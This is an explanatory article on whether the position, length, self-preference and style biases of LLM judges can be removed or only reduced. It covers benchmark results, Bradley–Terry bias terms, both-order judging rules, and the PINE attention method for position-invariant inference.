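# Can the Biases of LLM Judges Be Removed, or Only Reduced?

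## What is a biased LLM judge, and what would removing the bias mean?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of other language models. It receives a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or a choice, usually with a short explanation. The need for such judges arose with chat assistants. A simple program can grade a multiple-choice test, but it can't tell which of two travel blog posts is more engaging. People can judge this, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures compare an answer with a reference text, and Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that such measures often miss fluency, coherence and creativity.

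In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it scores each answer alone, often from 1 to 10. Pairwise judging picks up finer differences than pointwise judging but scales worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. The two formats can also contradict each other. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet choose the second when comparing them side by side.

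*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists leaderboards and training reward models among the main uses of these verdicts. A system's place on a leaderboard depends on how often the judge picks its answers. A reward model is a language model that gives an answer a single numerical score. Developers fit it to a large set of preferences, which may come from people or from an LLM judge, and then train a chat model to write answers that score highly. If the preferences lean towards long answers, this training rewards the chat model for length.

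### Position, length and self-preference

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name and argued for it. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and ran Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Excluding ties, GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, agreed with expert human raters on 85% of MT-Bench votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. They also described three biases that researchers have been working on since.

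**Position bias** is a systematic preference for an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. It chose whichever answer came first, and both times the reason it gave was that the winner was more detailed. In a wider test, they took both answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and showed them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. The test was hard, since people could not always tell the two answers apart either.

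**Length bias**, also called verbosity bias, is a systematic preference for longer (or shorter) answers beyond what the length adds to quality. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase every item without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. One answer on molecular biology then explained transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each chose the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Each padded answer and its original come close to the content-equivalent pairs that later researchers look for, in which the two answers differ only in presentation and the right verdict is a tie.

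**Self-preference bias** means that a judge favours its own or its model family's answers beyond what their quality warrants. If human raters split evenly between a GPT-4 answer and a rival's, and GPT-4 picks its own 60% of the time, the extra ten points look like self-preference. Zheng and colleagues, who called the effect self-enhancement, found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people gave them, and Claude-v1 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there were few data, so they could not tell whether the models had the bias. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which they saw no easy way to do. A strong model may also choose its own answers because they are better, a possibility that *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen,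 Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines.

All three biases persist. Google's guidance on auditing LLM judges still warns of judges that favour longer answers, react to the order of the options and score related models more highly. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on the guidance at the end of October.

### Bias is not noise

A judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places may be biased or just noisy. Bias shifts verdicts in a constant direction, while noise is random variation, such as when the same judge gives different verdicts on the same prompt. Distinguishing them requires repeated runs in each order, because either one could change the verdict after a single swap.

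Suppose four judges compare answers X and Y, twenty times with X first and twenty times with Y first. The numbers are invented.

| Judge | X wins when X is first | X wins when Y is first | Wins for whichever answer is first | Chance that one swap changes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% | 0% |
| Biased | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 50% | 42% |
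| Both | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 75% | 58% |

The noisy judge has no position bias. It picks X 70% of the time in either order, but running each order once will still produce two different winners in 42% of attempts. A researcher who did only that would find it hard to distinguish this judge from the last one, which does favor the first answer. A gap between the second and third columns is bias, while variation within one column is noise. With only twenty runs per order, a gap of three or four wins could still be chance.

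Published figures sometimes mix bias with random inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports "positional bias" of 25.3% to 76.2% for three models, but its measure counts every verdict that fails to reverse when the answers are swapped, so a judge that picked at random would score about 50%. Yagubyan found that two small OpenAI judges departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of repeated trials. The protocol also shuffled the answers between trials, so some of that 13.6% may be position bias.

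Bias is easiest to separate from noise in judges whose verdicts hardly vary. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, yet its position bias of 0.192 was the largest of the 21 judges. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and as biased as the measure allows. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found the same pattern in a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When the verdicts from both orders were combined into one result per pair, the model returned the same result every time on the 500 pairs it judged three times. But across 4,000 pairs, swapping the answers left its verdict unchanged only 85.8%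 of the time. Noise can hardly explain the other 14.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent across orders (89.4%) but less repeatable (86.8%), so noise may well explain some of the verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped.

Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict reduces noise. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict of 11 trials matched that of 50 trials with 95% probability on average. Repetition doesn't reduce bias, because a biased judge's verdict is still biased after 50 trials.

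### The bias as a term in a formula

Leaderboards usually turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each system has a quality score θ, and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference between their scores. With a term for a bias added, the model is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + b\,z), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

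The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The variable z records the feature that should not matter. For position, z is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. For length, z is the difference in length between the two answers. For self-preference, z is +1 if the judge wrote A, −1 if it wrote B and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the size of the bias, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary model. *DIAL* (2026) traces the version with an order effect to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

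Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a model with all three terms to MT-Bench verdicts. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by about 18%. Being from the judge's own family raised them by about half, though this estimate is given without an interval. The position term leaned towards the second answer, but its interval includes zero, so the direction is uncertain. Their argument from the formula is stronger than these estimates. If b is not zero and the analyst leaves it out, the estimate of θ includes its effect, and further comparisons under the same protocol only narrow the interval around a wrong value.

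### Three things "removing a bias" can mean

In the strictest sense, removal means elimination, where the feature cannot affect the verdict at all for any input in a stated class. For position, this property is called order invariance, which means that reordering the candidate answers cannot change the verdict. Some researchers try to build it into the judge's architecture.

In a weaker sense, a bias is removed if its effect *averages to zero over many verdicts*. Individual verdicts may still be wrong because of the feature, but the errors cancel. Randomizing the order of the answers is meant to achieve this for position. Length-controlled win rates are meant to do something similar for length, by estimating how a comparison would come out if the answers were equally long. This is a form of mitigation, which also includes making an effect smaller.

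Removal can also mean that the judge *agrees with a reference standard on every group of answers*. The standard might be human votes, expert labels or known correct answers. If it favours the longer answer in 60% of pairs about programming and 45% of pairs about history, the judge should favour it at the same rates.

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a judge that tosses a fresh coin for each comparison passes the test of averages, because order, length and authorship have no effect on its average verdict. But it is not strictly order-invariant, since a second toss after the answers are swapped may come out differently. A judge that always picks the answer that comes first alphabetically is strictly order-invariant, but it is as useless as the coin.

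Averages also hide errors that cancel out. A judge that overrates long answers about programming and underrates long answers about history by the same amount has no length bias on average, but it misjudges long answers in both subjects.

Even where the cancelling works, the judge loses resolution, the ability to detect real but moderate differences in quality. In the formula, let A be slightly worse than B, with θ lower by 0.3, so that an unbiased judge would pick A 43% of the time. If the judge strongly prefers the first position, with b = 2, A wins 85% of the time when it stands first and 9% when it stands second, an average of 47%. B is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk by more than half, and a study would need many more comparisons to detect it.

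Measuring agreement by group can miss a bias if nobody checks the right groups. Suppose human votes split evenly on a set of answer pairs, and the order within each pair is random. A judge that always picks the first answer will match that even split in every subject and at every length. The bias appears only when someone groups the pairs by which answer came first.

### Who decides what quality is

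Requiring that a verdict not depend on order assumes only that order is irrelevant, which nobody disputes. The test of averages is nearly as easy to apply to position, since swapping the answers changes only their order. Length and authorship are harder, since a longer answer may be longer because it is more complete, and a judge's own answer may really be the better one. Somebody has to decide how much length adds to quality before anyone can say that its effect averages to zero "beyond what the length adds to quality". Agreement with a reference standard requires the same decision, and whoever chose the standard makes it.

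The usual choice is human raters, who have tastes of their own. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive human votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model with style terms to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where the public compares chatbots. Among formatting features, bold text had the strongest association with winning. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, or 11% after accounting for length and language. Length went with 8.3% higher odds. They do not call this bias, because length may reflect completeness. When they adjusted the ranking for all these features, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more, but the ranking came no closer to external benchmarks of ability. Voters showed no overall preference for either position,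 as the answer in the first slot won 49.94% of the votes.

When human votes are the standard, a judge can ignore the position of the answers and still match the votes, but it may not be able to ignore their length and do the same. If voters like length for its own sake, a judge must share that preference to match their votes. Matching people's preferences is a reasonable aim for a company that wants to know which assistant its customers will like, but a poor one for anyone who wants to know which assistant is right. LLM judges also have some preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that LLM evaluators favoured the more sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, while people favoured it about 50% of the time.

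Human verdicts can also change. When an expert's vote in the MT-Bench study differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. A single vote from an anonymous website user is even less reliable. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the team behind Chatbot Arena, which found that when twelve LLM judges all picked the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either the twelve share a bias or many of the votes are noise, and one vote per comparison is not enough to tell which.

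Testing judges against known correct answers avoids the problem of taste, but it works only for questions that have such answers. It can also change which judges look good. Norman and colleagues measured how much judges agreed with each benchmark's standard beyond chance. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the standard is expert preference, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the standard is objective correctness.

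## How biased are current judges, and does greater capability cure it?

In 2023, GPT-4 favored padded answers far less often than GPT-3.5 did, and swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict less often. These results raised hopes that the biases would disappear as models improved, with no special effort. Later measurements only partly support this. More capable judges are less biased on average, but with many exceptions, and the same judge can be nearly unbiased on one task and badly biased on another.

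### Twelve features that should not matter

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark covering 12 biases. Seven concern an answer's style: its length, formatting, assertiveness, emotional tone, flattery of the user, citations of authorities and concrete detail. Two concern a stated gender or race. The other three concern things outside the answers: their order, a claim that most people prefer one of them, and a "wait, wait, wait" inserted between them, which makes the second look like a correction of the first.

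Each test starts from a pair of answers that people have ranked. For style, a Gemini model rewrites both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A plain and correct "0.9 > 0.11" might then face a wordier answer that gets the comparison wrong. For identity, the better answer gains an opening such as "I am a woman". For position, the better answer moves from first place to second. Zhou and colleagues then count how many correct verdicts the change overturns, and call the result the bias sensitivity rate (BSR):

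$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the change}}$$

These are the results for six general-purpose models, each tested on 4,504 pairs. The last column is the difference between the two flip counts as a share of all pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy before | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss of accuracy |
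|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 10.3 points |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 2.2 points |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about three and a half times as robust as GPT-3.5 by the BSR, and ten times as robust by the net loss of accuracy. The measures differ because the BSR ignores verdicts that flip from wrong to right. The alterations favour the worse answer, so bias towards the added features should only flip verdicts from right to wrong, whereas random variation flips about as many in each direction. Subtracting the wrong-to-right flips from the right-to-wrong flips therefore gives an estimate of the effect of bias. This leaves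 969 of GPT-3.5's 1,087 right-to-wrong flips, but only 93 of Claude's 384. On this reading, about three quarters of Claude's right-to-wrong flips are due to instability.

That much instability is plausible. A judge would produce 291 flips in each direction by chance if it chose between the two answers at random on about 1,160 pairs, a quarter of the set. It would then repeat its own verdict on 87% of pairs, close to the 86.8% repeatability that Han and Kim measured for Claude Opus 5.5 on other data. But a significance test by Zhou and colleagues shows that the surplus of 93 is too large to be chance.

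The subtraction is still rough, because some flips from wrong to right are caused by bias rather than chance. A judge biased against bold text becomes more accurate when the bold text moves to the worse answer, and a judge biased toward the second position becomes more accurate when the better answer moves there. The subtraction treats both effects as noise. The benchmark may also understate the bias of strong judges because of how Zhou and colleagues filtered the pairs. After the rewriting, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro recheck the style and identity pairs and dropped those where its choice differed from the human ranking, including 209 of the 500 length pairs. This removes rewrites that really changed which answer was better, but also pairs where the added feature led Gemini to choose the worse answer. The remaining pairs are probably easier for any judge with similar biases.

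Running every judge twice on the unaltered pairs would give a direct estimate of the instability. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calls a judge's agreement with itself across repeated runs "self-reliability" and notes that existing benchmarks lack this figure for human annotators, so it is hard to say whether a judge that changes 13% of its verdicts is less consistent than a person.

Accuracy on the unaltered pairs doesn't determine the BSR either. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, but BSRs of 23.3% and 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to larger and cleaner preference data. The worst of the 18 judges, at 42.4%, was Prometheus 7B, which its developers had fine-tuned specifically for judging. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the low BSRs of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reasoning before the verdict. But Kimi K2, a large model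 without a separate reasoning stage, has nearly the same BSR as o4-mini, so model size may explain the low rates as well as reasoning does. Even o4-mini lost 30.5% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was the longer one.

### Newer models and position bias

The judges in JudgeBiasBench date from 2025 or earlier. Norman and colleagues included models released up to March 2026 and found that frontier and reasoning models had less position bias than small, cheap ones. On MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that went to the first answer was within half a percentage point of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 points away for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

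OpenAI's main models, by contrast, showed more position bias as they became more capable. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, chance-corrected agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61, while position bias on MT-Bench rose from 4.5 to 5.3 to 8.3 points. The small GPT-5.4-mini, a much weaker judge than GPT-5.4, had a bias of only 1.3 points. Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation between JudgeBench agreement and freedom from position bias is about 0.6. More capable judges therefore tend to have less position bias, but capability is a poor predictor of any single model's bias.

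Norman and colleagues had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which can reason at length before answering, would all stay below 5 points, but only Gemini did. This is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't cure bias, because the team switched reasoning off to keep the judges comparable. The figures could be better or worse with it on.

### The same judge on two tasks

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured position bias on a different task. They had three inexpensive models each judge 1,000 pairs of machine-written news summaries in both orders. The summaries came from SummEval, a dataset with human scores. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, so noise should explain little of the result. The counts below cover the pairs where the verdict changed with the order.

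| Judge | Chose the second answer both times | Chose the first answer both times | Other changes | Position coefficient β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 794 | 1 | 113 | −2.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 273 | 27 | 29 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68 | 38 | 36 | −0.11 |

The coefficient comes from a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. If θ measures how much better A is than B, the log-odds that the judge picks A over B are

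$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \ \text{ with A first}, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta \ \text{ with A second}.$$

Adding the two equations cancels β and leaves θ, and subtracting them leaves β. With only one order, we couldn't distinguish a preference for A from a preference for the first position. For two equally good answers, θ is zero and the odds of choosing the first are e^(2β). Leaving ties aside, Claude Haiku 4.5 would then choose the first answer less than 1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 24% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 44%. The credible interval for DeepSeek's coefficient includes zero, though a split of 68 to 38 would be unusual for a judge with no position bias.

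On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a position bias of only 4.1 points for the same Claude Haiku 4.5, slightly less than GPT-4o-mini's 4.7. On the summaries, Haiku chose the second answer in at least 1,588 of 2,000 verdicts, which would be a bias of at least 29 points on the same scale. Someone choosing between the two judges by their MT-Bench results would have seen no reason to avoid Haiku for summaries.

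Difficulty is one possible explanation. Order can't overturn the verdict when one answer is far better, and two summaries of the same article may differ little. But with a coefficient of −2.35, a judge picks the first answer only when it otherwise favours that answer by odds of more than about 110 to 1. For difficulty alone to shrink the bias to 4 points on MT-Bench, roughly nine pairs in ten would need a gap that large, which seems unlikely when human experts agree with one another only 81% of the time on that benchmark. The bias itself more likely changed with the task. The prompts may also have differed, and these data cannot separate the two effects.

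Other results also suggest that position bias depends on the combination of judge, task and prompt. Norman and colleagues measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdict on MT-Bench and on the harder JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was three times as high on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench (38.0% against 12.7%), but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it was about two fifths lower. *DIAL* cites earlier work in which sensitivity to order varied with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accordingly advises researchers to check an automatic grader on the specific task before relying on it.

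### Length and style

Norman and colleagues come closest to reporting that length bias has been eliminated. They measured the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers, and found that it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They recommend that people validating a judge stop prioritizing length bias under standard pairwise prompts, but they don't claim that it has disappeared under other prompts or tasks.

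Tests with purpose-made pairs, by contrast, do find length bias in some judges. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared five judges, partly on 375 controlled pairs, and scored their preference for length, with zero as neutral. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash preferred longer answers, scoring from +0.24 to +0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When one answer had been cut short, all five chose the complete one in at least 88% of cases, so they were not judging by length alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash has one of the lowest correlations in Norman and colleagues' data, 0.0009, but this doesn't rule out a length bias, because opposite errors can cancel in a correlation over naturally occurring answers.

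*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found that when a judge scored two answers almost equally, the longer one won from 55% of the time for judges from the Qwen family to 81% for Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model. For five judges, however, most of the association between length and winning disappeared after accounting for the strength of the model that wrote the answer, which suggests that those judges were rewarding stronger models that happen to write more. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found a preference for elaborate answers in cheap judges but not in frontier ones.

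Formatting may now be a larger problem than position bias. In Soumik's tests, style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly favouring text with headings, bold type and lists over plain prose, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. JudgeBiasBench similarly found that attractive formatting overturned 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, more than any of the other 11 features.

Published tests of these three biases have not kept up with new models. Han and Kim's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 cover only position bias. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested another recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for a related weakness in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026). They showed it an answer that recommended melatonin for a 10-year-old without suggesting a visit to a doctor. Haiku found a violation when the prompt contained only a rule against giving regulated advice,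 but found none when the prompt contained all of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, which includes that rule.

All the models Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. Some of this leniency could be legitimate if another rule creates an exception, but that would not explain why a longer list so regularly produces it. Further training and clearer rules helped, but prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not do so reliably.

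### Who claims a cure

Few researchers expect capability alone to remove these biases. Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier models reduce position bias without eliminating it. Zhou and colleagues describe length, position and formatting biases as especially hard to eliminate. They suggest that models acquire these preferences in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but their experiments don't examine pretraining. The only bias researchers claim to have eliminated is position bias, by building judges in which the order of the answers cannot matter. Others leave bias in place and try to set a limit on how much harm it can do.

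Google's October 2026 guidance is about auditing judges rather than removing their biases. Lagonsin quotes the company as saying that LLM judges "are not objective arbiters of truth", and describes three steps. The first is to score the same output several times and check how much the scores vary. This detects noise but not bias, so a judge as repeatable as Qwen 3 8B would pass easily. An auditor would have to add a swap test.

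The second step is to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Google's developer documentation, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, explains why: if half the items deserve a pass, two people tossing coins will agree 50% of the time. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is how often the two raters actually agree and p_e is how often luck alone would make them agree. The documentation recommends a kappa of at least 0.61. None of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges reaches that on MT-Bench, where the best scores 0.51, and eight reach it on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues blame chance for the gap between a kappa of about 0.48 and the familiar 85% agreement. Chance can't be the whole reason, because with chance agreement of one third, 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. Their percentages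 also leave out the pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.

Correcting for chance matters most when a judge is lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, tested how well 14 models could check feedback for errors. It reports that the models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but too often accepted invalid feedback. A model's Elo rating, which is based on how often it wins comparisons with other models, did not predict how well it caught invalid feedback.

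Google's third step is to use several judges, either by giving each a single criterion or by running at least two models on the same output. Two models that share a bias will agree and still be wrong, so *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that opposite position effects cancel when judges are combined, but all three of their judges leaned towards the second answer, so a simple vote among them would keep the bias. A small amount of human labelling may help more. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* used five human-labelled datasets to estimate how often each judge accepts valid feedback and rejects invalid feedback, then corrected for both rates. The largest error fell to 1.2%, half that of the best combination of 14 models.

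## Can position bias be removed?

Judging a pair of answers in both orders, and combining the verdicts with a rule that treats the two runs alike, stops the order from affecting the result. Swapping the answers only exchanges the two runs, so the combined verdict stays exactly the same. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* calls this a symmetrized protocol and uses it for every pair. Depending on the rule, the combined verdict may still differ from the one an unbiased judge would have given.

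### Judging both orders

Suppose that answer A is better than B by 0.5 in the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the judge favours the first position with b = 1.36. Both numbers are log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An unbiased judge would pick A with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. This judge picks A with probability

$$\sigma(0.5 + 1.36) = 0.87 \ \text{ with A first}, \qquad \sigma(0.5 - 1.36) = 0.30 \ \text{ with A second}.$$

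Here is what four ways of combining the two orders give for A:

| Rule | Result for A |
|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 0.58 |
| Average the two log-odds, then convert to a probability | 0.62 |
| Count a split verdict as a tie, worth half a win | 0.58 |
| Count a split verdict as a tie and drop the ties | 0.73 |

All four rules are order-invariant, but only averaging the log-odds recovers the unbiased value. A's log-odds are 1.86 when it comes first and −0.86 when it comes second, and their average is 0.5 because the position term cancels. Averaging the probabilities doesn't cancel it, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less as it nears 0 or 1. Here, being first raises A's chance by 24 points, while being second lowers it by 33. The average probability of 0.58 corresponds to a quality gap of only 0.33, about a third less than the unbiased value of 0.5.

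The tie rules come from a cautious procedure that Zheng and colleagues suggested for MT-Bench, in which an answer wins only if it wins in both orders. If the two runs are independent, A wins both 26% of the time and loses both 9% of the time, and the other 65% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win always gives the same figure as averaging the probabilities. Dropping the ties exaggerates A's lead, giving it a 73% win rate. The odds of A winning both runs rather than losing both are e^(2 × 0.5), whatever the value of b, so the position term cancels but the quality gap doubles. An analyst can correct for this by halving the log-odds.

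If the judge's verdicts hardly vary between runs, the tie rule loses even more information. A judge that always returned its more probable verdict would choose whichever answer came first, so this pair would always be a tie. On the news summaries from the previous section, the tie rule would turn 795 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,000 pairs into ties for this reason. The results would not depend on the order of the summaries, but they would contain almost no information about which summaries are better.

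Averaging log-odds works only if position bias is equally strong in both orders. Suppose going first adds 1.36 to A's log-odds but only 0.80 to B's, perhaps because a long answer benefits more from being read first. The log-odds for A are then 1.86 and −0.30, and averaging them gives A a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.62. The two verdicts can't reveal this error, because two measurements can't determine three unknowns (the judge's unbiased preference and the bias in each order). Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in over 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges that position bias varies by judge and task and depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers. That variation alone doesn't make averaging fail, because judge, task and gap are the same in both orders of a pair.

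In practice, the analyst also needs the judge's probabilities, but many judges return only a verdict. The analyst can estimate the probabilities from repeated runs, but if the judge picks A in 20 of 20 runs, the estimated log-odds are infinite. If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the probability of the final letter is also of little use, because the explanation has usually already determined the verdict. Estimating the position term from many pairs at once avoids some of these problems but needs further assumptions.

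### The cost of more orders

Exact invariance for one pair requires running the judge twice, once in each order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) suggests a way to avoid some of the second runs. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a judge's internal activations, to predict from a single run whether the verdict would change after a swap. The probes worked on all four judges tested and outperformed predictions based on the verdict and other information available outside the model. A user could then run the second order only where a change was likely. This gives up the guarantee of invariance, because a prediction can be wrong, and it requires access to the model's internals.

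When the judge reads k answers in one prompt, there are k! possible orders, which is 6 for three answers, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, timed a majority vote over all orders on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options. A small model took 358 seconds to answer the questions once and 8,621 seconds with the vote.

Rotating k answers requires only k runs and puts each answer in each position once. But the vote may still depend on which order the user started from. The rotations of ABC are ABC, BCA and CAB, while those of ACB are ACB, CBA and BAC, so the two sets have no order in common. Judging every pair of answers in both orders makes the result exactly invariant to the starting order. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so this takes 90 short runs.

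Some systems don't even shuffle the candidates they judge. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that runs a judge three times over its candidate solutions, always in the same order. It lists the fixed order as a limitation and shuffling as a natural improvement. Shuffling would take almost no effort, but it only makes the bias average out over many verdicts.

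Sorting the answers alphabetically before showing them to the judge gives exact invariance without extra calls to the judge, because it reads the same prompt whatever order the answers arrive in. But a judge that favours the first position now favours answers that start with an early letter. If one chatbot tends to begin with "Certainly" and another with "Sure", the first gains a permanent advantage. Something still has to determine the order, and the judge will favour whichever answer that places first. Methods that build invariance into the model have the same problem.

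### Where order enters a transformer

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which update these vectors layer by layer. Most operations in a layer act on one token at a time and give the same result wherever the token stands. Attention is the operation that combines information from different tokens. From each token's vector, the model computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and the new vector for token i is a weighted sum of values:

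$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}\, e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m M_{im}\, e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

The weight is large when the query of token i matches the key of token j. Both vectors have dimension d. The mask M is 1 if token i may attend to token j and 0 otherwise.

The order of the terms makes no difference to a sum. Without something extra, attention would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, show that order enters a transformer in only two places:

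- The *position encoding* changes queries and keys according to where their tokens stand. The most common kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each vector by an angle that grows with its position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them.
- The *causal mask* lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. LLMs have this mask because they learn by predicting the next token, and a model that could read ahead would have nothing to predict.

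When a prompt contains two answers, the causal mask lets the model use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Removing the position encoding would not remove this asymmetry. Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof that a model can reconstruct the full order of its input from the causal mask alone.

In experiments where a model had to find a fact in one of 20 documents, Wang and colleagues found that the causal mask generally favours distant text and RoPE favours nearby text. The relative strength of the two effects may differ between models, which could be one reason why some judges favour the first answer and others the last.

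### PINE: letting the answers draw on each other

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE (position-invariant inference), changes how an existing model calculates attention, without retraining it. For a judge comparing two answers, X and Y, it works as follows.

1. PINE opens the mask between the answers, so that the tokens of X can draw on Y and those of Y on X. Within each answer, the causal mask stays, because the order of words in a sentence matters.
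2. When the tokens of X draw on other text, PINE numbers the positions as if X came last. When the tokens of Y do so, it numbers them as if Y came last. The model learned to draw only on earlier text, and this keeps every calculation close to that experience.
3. For the text after the answers, including the verdict, PINE has to put one answer nearer than the other. It computes the attention that each answer would receive without any position encoding, averages this over the answer's tokens, and puts the answer with the higher score nearer.

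With more than two answers, PINE also uses these importance scores in step 2 to arrange the other answers. The score of answer Y for answer X is

$$\text{Importance}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{i \in X,\ j \in Y} \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where |Y| is the number of tokens in Y, and the softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. PINE repeats the whole procedure in every layer, for every token and in each of the parallel attention calculations, or heads, within a layer.

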